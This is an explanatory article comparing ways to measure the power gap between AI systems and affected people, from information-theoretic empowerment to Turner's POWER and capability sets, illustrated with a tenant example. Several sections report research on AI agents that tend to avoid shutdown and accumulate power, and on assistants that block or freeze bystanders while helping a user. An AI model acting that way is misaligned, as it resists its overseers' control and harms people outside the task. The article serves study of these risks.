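# Measuring the power gap between AI systems and humans: influence, attainable goals, capability sets and deprivation indices

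## What a power gap is, and what a measure of it has to do

The power gap between an AI system and a person it affects is the difference between what each can bring about, on a stated measure. The measure must be stated because there is no standard one. Information theorists measure how much an agent, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software, can change the world through its actions. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, average how well an agent could do at many different goals. Economists and philosophers who follow Amartya Sen look at the options a person really has, and poverty researchers count the essentials a person lacks. Sen and the poverty researchers developed their methods for people, not machines. Do those methods add anything to tracking how far AI systems outstrip the people they affect?

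Most tests of AI systems measure skill, meaning how well a system performs tasks. People writing about AI usually call this "capability", but in Sen's work a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, and the word has Sen's meaning below. Skill is rising fast, but a skill score shows little about what the people around a system can still get done. Science offers a mild example. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and heavy demand for checking AI output. Hours saved are therefore a poor guide to how much more a scientist who wants a tested hypothesis can now achieve.

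Health insurance offers a harsher example. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is testing a programme in which AI evaluates requests for prior authorization, which is approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, report delays and denials of care, operational chaos and accounts of harm to patients. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued the government for the programme's records and wants tighter legal limits on automated decisions, so they are not a neutral source. But Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, also found doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous", as well as federal officials who defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and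 contain costs.

Insurers use AI to deny care, and *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) advises patients to use it to appeal those denials. Both sides need many of the same skills, such as reading a medical file, comparing it with the terms of a policy and writing a letter. The same model, with the same test scores, could help an insurer take a treatment away or help a patient win it back.

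In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that people could lose influence to AI through many small transfers that nobody can reverse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour about 60%. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate workers. If AI takes over the work and the decisions, that reason weakens, and people become less able to steer these systems. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, as long as firms and governments under competitive pressure keep finding AI cheaper or better than people. Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which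 people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative kind is easier to miss because growth and living standards could look excellent throughout.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the scenario implausible as written. The paper argues that societies notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, whereas the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all increase risk. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that pressure on one system spills into the others. A state trying to protect workers, for instance, would face lobbying from companies that grow richer by replacing them. Jedlička's objection has some force against a forecast but much less against measurement, because people who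 are going to resist a loss of influence need some way to detect it.

Kulveit and colleagues ask for indicators including the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These would show who does the work and makes the decisions across a society, but not whether AI is adding to people's abilities or displacing their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish the two as an open question. Answering it requires comparing what a person could bring about with the system in place and without it.

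### States, goals and bits

The measures share a small vocabulary from the mathematics of decision-making, which an example can introduce. Ana is a tenant who deals with the office that manages her flat. Four outcomes matter to her: repair made, dispute settled, lease transferred, and lease ended.

A *state* describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as sending the office a request. The model also has a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everybody's actions, so what happens to Ana depends on the office's actions as well as her own. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. The *horizon* is the number of steps the model looks ahead.

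An agent's aims can be represented by a reward function or a goal. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the agent does well if its total is high. These numbers can express degrees of preference, such as Ana wanting the repair three times as much as the settlement. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a *goal* as the set of states in which the agent's aim is met. The goal "Repair made" contains every state in which the office has made the repair, whatever else is true, and Ana either reaches one of those states or does not. Some aims also concern the route, such as settling the dispute without going to court. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that these aims also become sets of states once each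 state includes a record of the history that led to it.

The *attainment probability* of a goal is the chance that an agent reaches it if the agent pursues it. The definition is conditional because it matters that Ana could end her lease this year, even if she has no wish to. Suppose that each request for a repair succeeds with probability 1/2, and that she can ask again after a refusal. Her attainment probability for the repair is 1/2 over a horizon of one step and 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8, over three steps. Many modellers also discount, multiplying a success at step *t* by γ*ᵗ* for some number γ below 1, so that later success counts for less. With γ = 0.9, the three-step figure becomes 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.81 × 1/4 + 0.729 × 1/8, or about 0.74. These three figures differ only because of the modeller's choice of horizon and discount.

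Several of the measures are expressed in *bits*. An agent that can choose with certainty among *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of choice, so one outcome gives zero bits, two give one bit, and eight give three. Each doubling of the options adds one bit. The logarithm also lets the bits from separate choices be added together. A diner who picks one of eight dishes and one of two drinks has sixteen possible meals, which is four bits, three from the dish and one from the drink.

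Bits measure information as well. An observer who learns which of *k* equally likely things happened gains log₂ *k* bits. If the chances *p* are unequal, the average gain is the *entropy*, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is smaller. Tossing a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives an average of only 0.47 bits, because the observer could usually have guessed the result. Using one unit for both choice and information lets mathematicians apply theorems from communication engineering to the study of agents. But bits don't measure how much a choice matters, so a bit of choice over whether the heating works counts the same as a bit of choice over the typeface of the bill.

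### Power to, power over, and the choices behind a number

Power *to* do something is the ability to bring it about. Power *over* someone is the ability to affect what that person does or can do. The two often go together, but not always. An AI system that finds a new proof exercises power to do something without reducing anyone's options. A crude filter that rejects every form with an empty box has a great deal of power over applicants, even though it has almost no skill.

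The power gap compares the system's "power to" with Ana's. "Power over" enters because each party is part of the other's surroundings. If Ana gets her repair with probability 1 when the office cooperates and 0 when it refuses, the office has power over her with respect to the repair, and the difference between the two probabilities measures how much.

The gap is easy to write as a subtraction but hard to put a value on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, subtract the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to constrain AI from the consequential things that AI systems can do. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scalar measure, so the difference is only shorthand until someone defines both in commensurate terms. They also warn that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, and that an unchanged gap may already be unsafe.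 The power gap instead subtracts what affected people can bring about, but it has the same measurement problem. Anyone who wants a number has to decide whose options to count, what those options concern, what period to cover, and what to assume about the other party's behaviour.

A measure of the power gap has to specify whose options it counts on the human side, Ana's alone or those of all the tenants in the building. Specifying the AI side is harder. When a Medicare patient's request fails, the patient faces both the software and the agency that gave it authority. The software looks very powerful if the measure credits it with all of that authority, but like a harmless text classifier if the authority is left out.

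The analyst also has to decide whether to count every difference an agent could make to the world or only the differences that bear on some list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Heitzig and Potham also favor counting by goals. They regard the ability to attain goals as a key aspect of power, citing the political theorist Steven Lukes, and they fault a pure count of influence for having no clear interpretation in those terms. The drawback of their choice is that somebody has to supply the list of goals.

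Whether someone can get something can depend on the time horizon. Suppose an insurer refuses a scan and the patient wins it on appeal two months later. She could get the scan within a year but not within a week, and with some illnesses she would need it within a week.

The assumption about the other party is the least visible of these choices and may well be the most important. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person's chance of attaining a goal depends on the AI system's policy and on how other people behave, averaged over the goals those people might have. It also depends on a model of how the person herself would act, including her limited knowledge and her mistakes, so an option that Ana has never heard of may add nothing to her score. An analyst could instead assume the worst of the other party. For example, an official might grant every request today but be free to refuse them all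 tomorrow. A measure based on what the official actually does would count everything Ana might ask for as attainable, while one based on what the official could do would count none of it as secure.

### A tenant, a clerk and an AI system

The following example is small enough that we can compute every measure by hand. In stage one, a clerk runs the office and brings about whichever of the four outcomes Ana asks for, without error or delay.

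In stage two, the landlord replaces the clerk with an AI system that decides the outcome. The system could select any of the four outcomes, but its policy selects the same one every time, whatever Ana asks for. Ana receives an online account where she can choose any one of 16 settings. Her choice changes only what her record looks like. A complete description of the world must now give both the outcome and the setting, so the world has 4 × 16 = 64 states.

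The example goes beyond common practice, though perhaps not by much. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that chatbots and virtual assistants on property platforms already answer renters' questions, which is much less than making decisions. The useless settings in the example resemble a world constructed by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, in which a person can freely flip a board of switches but cannot reach any of her goals.

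Before seeing any arithmetic, the reader may want to decide who is ahead, first between Ana in stage two and Ana in stage one, and then between Ana in stage two and the system.

Someone measuring *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into future states, would count the 16 settings in Ana's favour, because her choices change them. Someone using *POWER*, a formal average of how well an agent could do across many reward functions, would ask how many of those functions assign any value to the record. A follower of Sen would ask whether Ana's *capability set*, all the combinations of doings and beings really open to her, still contains the outcomes she has reason to value. Heitzig and Potham would list goals and combine her chances of attaining each one. A poverty researcher would list essentials, set a minimum for each, and count how many Ana now falls below. A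 tester of AI systems might think all this unnecessary and test how well the system handles tenancy cases, since skill is what anyone can test today, expecting its power over tenants to follow from that skill.

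## Influence measured in bits: the case for empowerment

An analyst who measures Ana's power by her goals has to find out what those goals are, and they may change. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv offered a way around this in *Empowerment*. They observe that more sugar nearby lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, higher rank in its group gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and more money in the bank lets a person do more things. In each case the agent gains influence over its own future, so they propose measuring that influence directly.

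Their measure needs only the actions open to an agent, the states that may follow, and the probabilities that connect them. A person, a company and an AI system all have these, so their influence can be measured in the same unit, and nobody can bias the comparison by choosing a convenient list of goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) add, in a later introduction to the field also titled *Empowerment*, that the values stay comparable even if an agent's body changes completely. That would be useful for tracking AI systems, because developers keep giving them new tools.

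Proponents of empowerment can accept that goals matter, because they claim that options help with most goals, including ones the agent doesn't have yet. Salge and colleagues point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, summarize the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

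A measure of an agent's options should capture how much its choice of action affects what happens next, which a count of its actions doesn't. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same result has no control, whereas an agent with two actions that reliably produce different results has a real choice. Information theory already has a quantity that measures this influence.

### From uncertainty to channel capacity

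Let *X* be the agent's action and *Y* the state that follows. The entropy H(*Y*) is an observer's uncertainty about the result before anything happens. The *conditional entropy* H(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the action. *Mutual information* is the difference between them:

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)

It is zero if the result is just as uncertain after the observer has seen the action, as when an office ignores every request.

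Mutual information depends on two things: how the world responds to each action, *p*(*y* | *x*), which engineers call the channel, and how often the agent takes each action, *p*(*x*). *Channel capacity* is the mutual information at the most favourable *p*(*x*):

C = max over *p*(*x*) of I(*X*; *Y*)

For an engineer this is the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as the sender, the world as the line, and what the agent later perceives as the message received. If the agent takes *n* actions in a row from state *s*, its *n-step empowerment* is

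E*ₙ*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) of I(*A*₁, …, *Aₙ*; *Sₙ* | *s*),

where *Sₙ* is the state after the last action, or the part of it that the agent can sense. The maximum doesn't describe how anyone behaves. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the maximising policy purely as a device for scoring the state. They also let each action depend on what has happened so far, while the original definition fixes the whole sequence in advance.

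In a world without noise, each sequence of actions has one result, so H(*Y* | *X*) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless square grid where it can move in four directions or stay put. Its 3,125 possible five-step sequences lead to only 61 different cells, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby lowers the figure slightly by blocking some paths. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can't perceive the box, the figure is again 5.93 bits.

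Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose Ana can ask for either a repair or a settlement, and a careless clerk does the other thing one time in ten. If she asks for each equally often, both results are equally likely and H(*Y*) is 1 bit. Once an observer knows what she asked for, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, the same as for the coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Her empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It would fall to zero if the clerk were wrong half the time, but it would be the full 1 bit if the clerk were always wrong, since she could then get the repair by asking for the settlement.

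Using the two requests equally often maximises influence here because the errors are symmetrical. For irregular noise, Salge and colleagues use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It usually starts by giving every action the same probability, then shifts probability towards actions whose results differ most from the average result, and repeats this step until the influence figure stops changing appreciably.

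### What an agent could do and what it does

If Ana asks for repairs nine times out of ten instead of half the time, repairs make up 82% of the results, H(*Y*) falls to 0.68 bits, and the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits. Her empowerment is still 0.53 bits because the careless clerk would respond to each request just as before.

The lower figure is her *effective empowerment*. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use this term for the information that actions carry under the policies agents actually follow. They take the mutual information between a person's current action and the state a random number of steps later, then add up these amounts over time, discounting later ones. The calculation also includes the other agents' policies, so a change in an AI system's behaviour can change a person's score.

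The difference between empowerment and effective empowerment matters for tracking. Analysts can estimate effective empowerment from records of what agents did, as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) does for AI systems. To estimate empowerment itself, they would need to know how the world would respond to actions the agent seldom or never takes. Effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment over the same channel and horizon, so an AI system with a low score may still have a lot of unused influence. A low score for a person is ambiguous too. Someone who eats the same lunch every day scores zero whether the canteen offers a long menu or only one dish.

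### The tenant's score

Ana's empowerment is easy to compute because her example has no noise. In stage one, with the clerk, she can reach four outcomes, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In stage two, she can only choose among the 16 account settings, so she has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The AI system can select any of four outcomes, so it has 2 bits.

So Ana's empowerment doubles in stage two, just as she loses all say over her flat, and she has 2 bits more than the system that took that say from her. The result is stranger still with effective empowerment. The system scores zero because it always selects the same outcome, so its actions carry no information. Ana scores 4 bits if she uses all the settings equally often, and zero if she never touches them.

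A defender of empowerment can reply that the calculation measures influence over the wrong part of the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines empowerment with a "sensor" that selects the components of the state the agent seeks to control. With a sensor that registers only the outcome, Ana has 2 bits in stage one and none in stage two, while the AI system has 2. Most people would find these numbers more sensible, but to get them, somebody had to decide that repairs count and account settings don't. Empowerment was attractive because nobody would have to make that kind of decision.

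### From measuring influence to helping people

Researchers first used empowerment to motivate artificial agents and to study how animals might evolve. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) suggest that a robot could choose its actions to keep a *human's* empowerment high. This would discourage the robot from injuring or obstructing her without requiring it to understand a word like "harm". In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets her pass, and low when the robot stands right next to her and gets in her way.

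Salge and Polani point out that control over something two agents share is limited, so if one has full control of it, the other has none. They also warn that the time horizon restricts the method. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead might pull someone back from a pit, but it would oppose any rule that limits people's freedom now to prevent damage years later.

Empowerment takes a lot of computation when there are many states and actions, so later work relied on proxies. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulates many random futures and measures how widely the final states vary. In one test, a simulated person in a small grid was surrounded by four blocks that an assistant could move. An assistant that maximised her empowerment, estimated directly by counting final states, got her to her goal in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer her goal took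 2.57 steps when it had only two candidates to choose between and one was right. When it treated every space as a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes put a block on her goal. An assistant using the variance proxy also succeeded in every trial, but took 6.71 steps. Du and colleagues then tested the proxy with real people steering a simulated lunar lander. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and the players succeeded more often.

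Variance is only a rough substitute. It reflects how uncertain the future is, H(*Y*), but not how much of that uncertainty remains once the person has acted, H(*Y* | *X*). Someone pushed around at random by a crowd has a highly variable future but hardly any control over it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is low and uniform.

Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment with neural networks instead. The networks learn to distinguish states that followed a given situation from states elsewhere in the data, once with the person's action as an input and once without it. The difference between the two scores shows how much the action changed the future. The team tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated player that imitates human play. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant earned an average reward of 91, compared with 69 for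 an assistant acting at random. An assistant using the variance proxy earned 5, so a bad proxy for empowerment can evidently be much worse than no guidance.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently long horizon, the square root of a person's effective empowerment is at most a constant times her average reward, so high effective empowerment guarantees some reward. The proof assumes that she tends to choose better actions, that she can eventually reach every state, and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. The last two assumptions fail for Ana, who can't reach most of the 64 states in stage two and has no reason to value one account setting over another. Myers and colleagues acknowledge other problems too. A couple who have a child give up many holiday options, but no one would want an assistant to talk them out of it for that reason. And anyone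 who can train an assistant to maximise a person's empowerment can reverse the sign of the objective and train one to minimise an opponent's.

### When helping one person disempowers another

All these experiments involve one person and one assistant. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), since revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a bystander. It is the best evidence so far that empowerment can show a loss that an AI system causes a person.

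They compare the bystander with herself under two different assistants, so their definition has the with-and-without form that tracking disempowerment requires. Let J(π) be the bystander's empowerment when the assistant follows policy π, added up over time with a discount and averaged over starting states. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander, relative to a reference policy π₀, if

D = J(π₀) − J(π) > 0.

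The definition doesn't mention intentions, or how much the user gains.

A theorem then gives conditions under which D must be positive. A trade-off action raises the user's empowerment by at least some fixed amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If the assistant takes such actions more than the reference policy does, by a total of η over time, the bystander loses at least ηδ. She ends up disempowered if everything else the assistant does differently restores less than that. The theorem is close to an accounting identity, since the condition on "everything else" assumes away most of the difficulty. But it does attribute the harm to the assistant's choices, so being able to block a corridor doesn't reduce the bystander's empowerment until the assistant blocks it.

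The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and neither reward depends on the other. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained the assistants by trial and error. Some learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander's empowerment played no part in the training. The reference policy was an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

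| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body of its own | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Among the assistants that maximise empowerment, the two most powerful kinds do the least harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant free to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to hurt the bystander by accident. An assistant with a body can also get in the way. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

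The choice of objective made no significant difference for assistants with bodies but a large one for those without. The difference was clearest when assistants could freeze the bystander. Goal-inferring assistants froze her constantly, perhaps because her movements interfered with the user's progress, and disempowered her in 96% of layouts. Assistants that maximised empowerment disempowered her in 27%. They already assumed that she moved at random, so they had less reason to stop her. An index of what AI systems are able to do would have ranked the two groups equally.

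Comparisons between rows need some caution because the baseline changes with the assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people will presumably sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the baseline and makes it harder for the trained assistant to look worse. The percentages also depend on the layout generator, which hems the user in with boxes at the start so that the assistant always has something to rearrange. The percentages are not estimates of how often assistants harm bystanders in homes or hospitals.

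Yang and colleagues object to counting the states that the bystander can reach, because such a count assumes that only her own actions determine where she ends up. That assumption is false when several agents are present. If the assistant shoves her from room to room, she reaches many states without choosing any of them. Empowerment uses mutual information, which subtracts the variation that her own actions don't explain. Switching the assistant's objective to a count of the user's reachable states didn't protect the bystander either. In the paper's first version, assistants trained on that count, on the variance proxy and on two other measures all disempowered her by blocking a corridor with a box.

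The bystander's loss in bits seems to be a real loss in these worlds. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose and the user's fell. Summing gives the two people equal weight, but other weights are possible, and somebody has to choose them.

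The experiments simulate people with route-finding programs whose responses are fixed. The bystander never learns to avoid the assistant, complains about it or gets someone to switch it off, so the results don't show whether real people would recover their influence or lose more of it. The estimate of empowerment is also crude, because it covers three steps and assumes that everybody moves at random. Yang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but this can't be right in general, since someone who always makes the same move has an effective empowerment of zero. The estimate is a lower bound on maximum empowerment, which is arguably more useful for tracking what people could do.

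The estimate works so well partly because it records only the square on which a person ends up and ignores where the boxes are. Both people's goals are also squares, so influence over the recorded part of the world is influence over what they want. For Ana, influence over what is recorded differs from influence over what she wants. If the clerk's conduct is the reference policy and the analyst records the full state, a single step of the same subtraction gives 2 − 4 = −2 bits, so by this measure the AI system has empowered her.

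## Average attainable reward: the formal definition of power-seeking

Empowerment gives a bit of control over Ana's account settings the same weight as a bit of control over her flat. An alternative is to measure how well an agent could achieve its goals, averaging over many possible goals because its actual ones are unknown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) define power this way in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, following the dispositional view in philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Someone in handcuffs, for example, has little power because she can pursue hardly any goals.

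Some researchers conjectured that intelligent systems would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, almost whatever their final goals were, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Others thought the worry came from projecting human instincts onto machines. To clarify the dispute mathematically, Turner and colleagues needed a number for how much power an agent has in a given state. An analyst can use that number to measure a power gap whether or not AI systems seek power.

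### What POWER averages

Suppose an agent is in state *s* and has reward function *R*. Its *optimal value*, V\*(*s*), is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can earn from *s*. Turner and colleagues choose a probability distribution over reward functions and define

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where E is the average over that distribution. Each reward function stands for a goal the agent might turn out to have, and the agent may use a different policy for each.

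The optimal value includes R(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in. The agent can't change that state, so Turner and colleagues subtract its reward. Otherwise a high-reward starting state would raise an agent's POWER even if the agent had no control over what came next. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future reward per step, and it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

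Under the simplest distribution, each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever then has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move to any one of *n* states and stay there gets the highest of *n* rewards. The chance that all *n* rewards fall below *x* is *xⁿ*, so the highest averages ∫₀¹ (1 − *xⁿ*) d*x* = *n*/(*n* + 1). That gives 2/3 for two states, 3/4 for three and 4/5 for four. Each extra state adds less POWER than the last. Going from four states to eight adds one bit of empowerment but raises POWER only from 0.80 to 0.89.

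POWER also depends on whether the agent can keep what it chooses. In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can move between two states but can stay in only one of them. If the other state has the higher reward, the agent can visit it only every second step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 if the agent cares only about the next step and falls towards 7/12 as it becomes more patient. One-step empowerment is one bit whether or not the agent can stay in both states.

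If an agent can get from either of two states to the other in a single step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So if Ana could return to the clerk the next day, POWER with γ close to 1 would barely change after the switch to the AI system. It would reflect losses that are hard to undo, which are the kind that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

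The standard definition of POWER compares positions and leaves out skill, because it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. A patient who has never heard of an appeal therefore scores as high as a lawyer in the same position. An AI system and a person with the same actions available would also have equal POWER, no matter how much better the system was at using them. This is a large gap, since skill may be much of an AI system's advantage. Turner and colleagues relax the best-policy assumption in an appendix.

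### Why most reward functions favour open options

An action is more *POWER-seeking* than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. Whether an optimal agent takes such actions depends on its reward function. For example, an agent rewarded only for being switched off will switch itself off. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about *most* reward functions, using a symmetry argument that works even in a very small case.

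Suppose an agent can go left, which leaves it in state A forever, or go right, where it can choose between B and C and stay there. The three states have rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Going right is best in four of the six possible orders, and going left is best only in the two where A has the reward of 3.

At least as many reward assignments favour right as favour left, and this can be proved without listing the orders. If an assignment makes left strictly better, A has more reward than both B and C. Swapping the rewards of A and B puts the highest reward at B, which makes right strictly better. Swapping again recovers the original assignment, so two different assignments can't become the same one after the first swap. Each assignment that favours left is therefore matched with a different one that favours right.

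The same argument works in larger worlds whenever the options on one side contain a *copy* of the options on the other, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The main theorem applies this argument to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, either in a single state or in a repeating cycle. If one collection of end points contains a copy of another, the optimal policy leads to the larger collection for most reward functions.

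Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. In one position, moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game, while the other directions keep thousands of end points within reach. Optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions considered don't resemble the game's real score.

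"Most" has a precise and rather weak meaning here. The theorem guarantees that, among all the ways to rearrange the rewards of any reward function (or any distribution over reward functions) across the states, at least as many favour the larger collection as favour the smaller one. This counts all rearrangements equally, but Turner and colleagues note that people may be much likelier to specify some than others, so the count isn't a probability that a real system will behave in a certain way.

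The theorem also assumes an optimal policy and a finite, fully observable world with the right symmetry, which irregular randomness can easily break. Even when these conditions hold, Turner and colleagues construct a world in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages the reward an agent can get across reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can raise the average without making the POWER-seeking action optimal for most.

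The theorem does not concern other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care a lot about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER disempower anyone else. This is the main question for the power gap, and the tenant example shows how much the answer can vary.

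### Ana's score and the system's

POWER is a measure for a single agent, so computing it for Ana means treating the AI system's behaviour as a fixed part of her surroundings, and computing it for the system means treating Ana's behaviour as fixed. If each party chooses once and the result lasts, the average future reward is the reward of the chosen state, whatever γ is, and the formula *n*/(*n* + 1) applies.

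The analyst still has to choose a distribution over reward functions. They could draw an independent uniform reward for each of the four outcomes and ignore the account settings, or draw one for every state of the world, which in stage two means each of the 64 combinations of outcome and setting.

| | Rewards on the four outcomes | Rewards on every state |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, stage one (clerk) | 4/5 | 4/5 |
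| Ana, stage two (AI system) | 1/2 | 16/17 |
| AI system, stage two | 4/5 | 4/5 |

With rewards on the outcomes, Ana falls from 4/5 to 1/2, well behind the system. With rewards on every state, she rises to 16/17, or about 0.94, and overtakes it. The world and what both parties can do in it are the same in both columns, so the change in ranking is due entirely to the reward distribution.

Unlike empowerment, POWER lets an analyst give the settings a small weight. Let the reward be *u* + *wv*, where *u* is a uniform draw for the outcome, *v* is a uniform draw for the setting, and *w* is the weight on settings. Ana's average is then 1/2 + 16*w*/17, and the system's is 4/5 + *w*/2. She is ahead only if *w* exceeds 0.68, and few people would think that the settings matter about two-thirds as much as the outcomes.

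The theorem gives no basis for choosing *w*, because it counts every rearrangement equally. Suppose that Ana gives each outcome a different reward and doesn't care about the settings. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ ways to rearrange those rewards among the 64 states, and only 24 of them keep the reward independent of the settings. Nearly all the rearrangements counted therefore represent people who care intensely about how their tenancy record looks.

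The ranking would stop depending on the distribution if the system could also choose the settings. It could then reach all 64 states, including the 16 that Ana can reach, so it could do at least as well as she could under any reward function.

### A human and an AI system in one grid

Treating the other party as fixed is harder to justify when both parties respond to each other, because each one's best policy then depends on the other's. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither party gains by deviating alone. A game can have several equilibria, so POWER could have several values. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), part of a series of forum posts, avoids this problem by fixing the order in which the agents learn.

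They draw a pair of reward functions, one for an agent that represents a human and one for an agent that represents a powerful AI. The human learns the best policy for its own rewards while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built it yet. Harris and simonsdsuo then freeze the human's policy and train the AI to do as well as it can against it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results. The human's score is

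POWER_H(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(*s*) − R_H(*s*)],

where V_H(*s*) is the value that the human's frozen policy earns once the trained AI is present. The AI's score has the same form, with its own rewards and its trained policy.

This order reflects a difference in learning speed. Humans learn much faster than evolution changes their environment, and a powerful AI might learn so much faster than humans that their behavior seems fixed. The human's score therefore measures how well plans made for a world without AI work in a world with it. A human who could adapt would do at least as well against the same AI policy, so the score is a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

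The first experiments use a 3 × 3 grid. The human and the AI can each stand on any of the nine squares, including the same one, which makes 81 joint states. Each agent gets a uniform random reward for every joint state. Harris and simonsdsuo then draw an *alignment plot* with one point per joint state, the human's POWER on one axis and the AI's on the other.

If the two agents always have identical rewards, their POWER is also identical and the points form a straight line. The human does slightly better with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because the AI uses the central position better and the human gains whatever the AI gains.

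If the two agents' rewards are independent, the correlation between their POWER scores is about −0.5. The human now has the most POWER when it stands in the centre and the AI is stuck in a corner. The AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human stands, apparently because the AI can exploit the human's frozen policy from almost anywhere. Harris and simonsdsuo call this pattern *instrumental misalignment by default*, since the agents' interests conflict although neither agent's goal involves the other's failure. They also tried mixtures, in which the two reward functions are identical with some probability and independent otherwise. The correlation between POWER scores rose to zero once the correlation between rewards reached about 0.2, though this figure depends on how they mixed the two cases.

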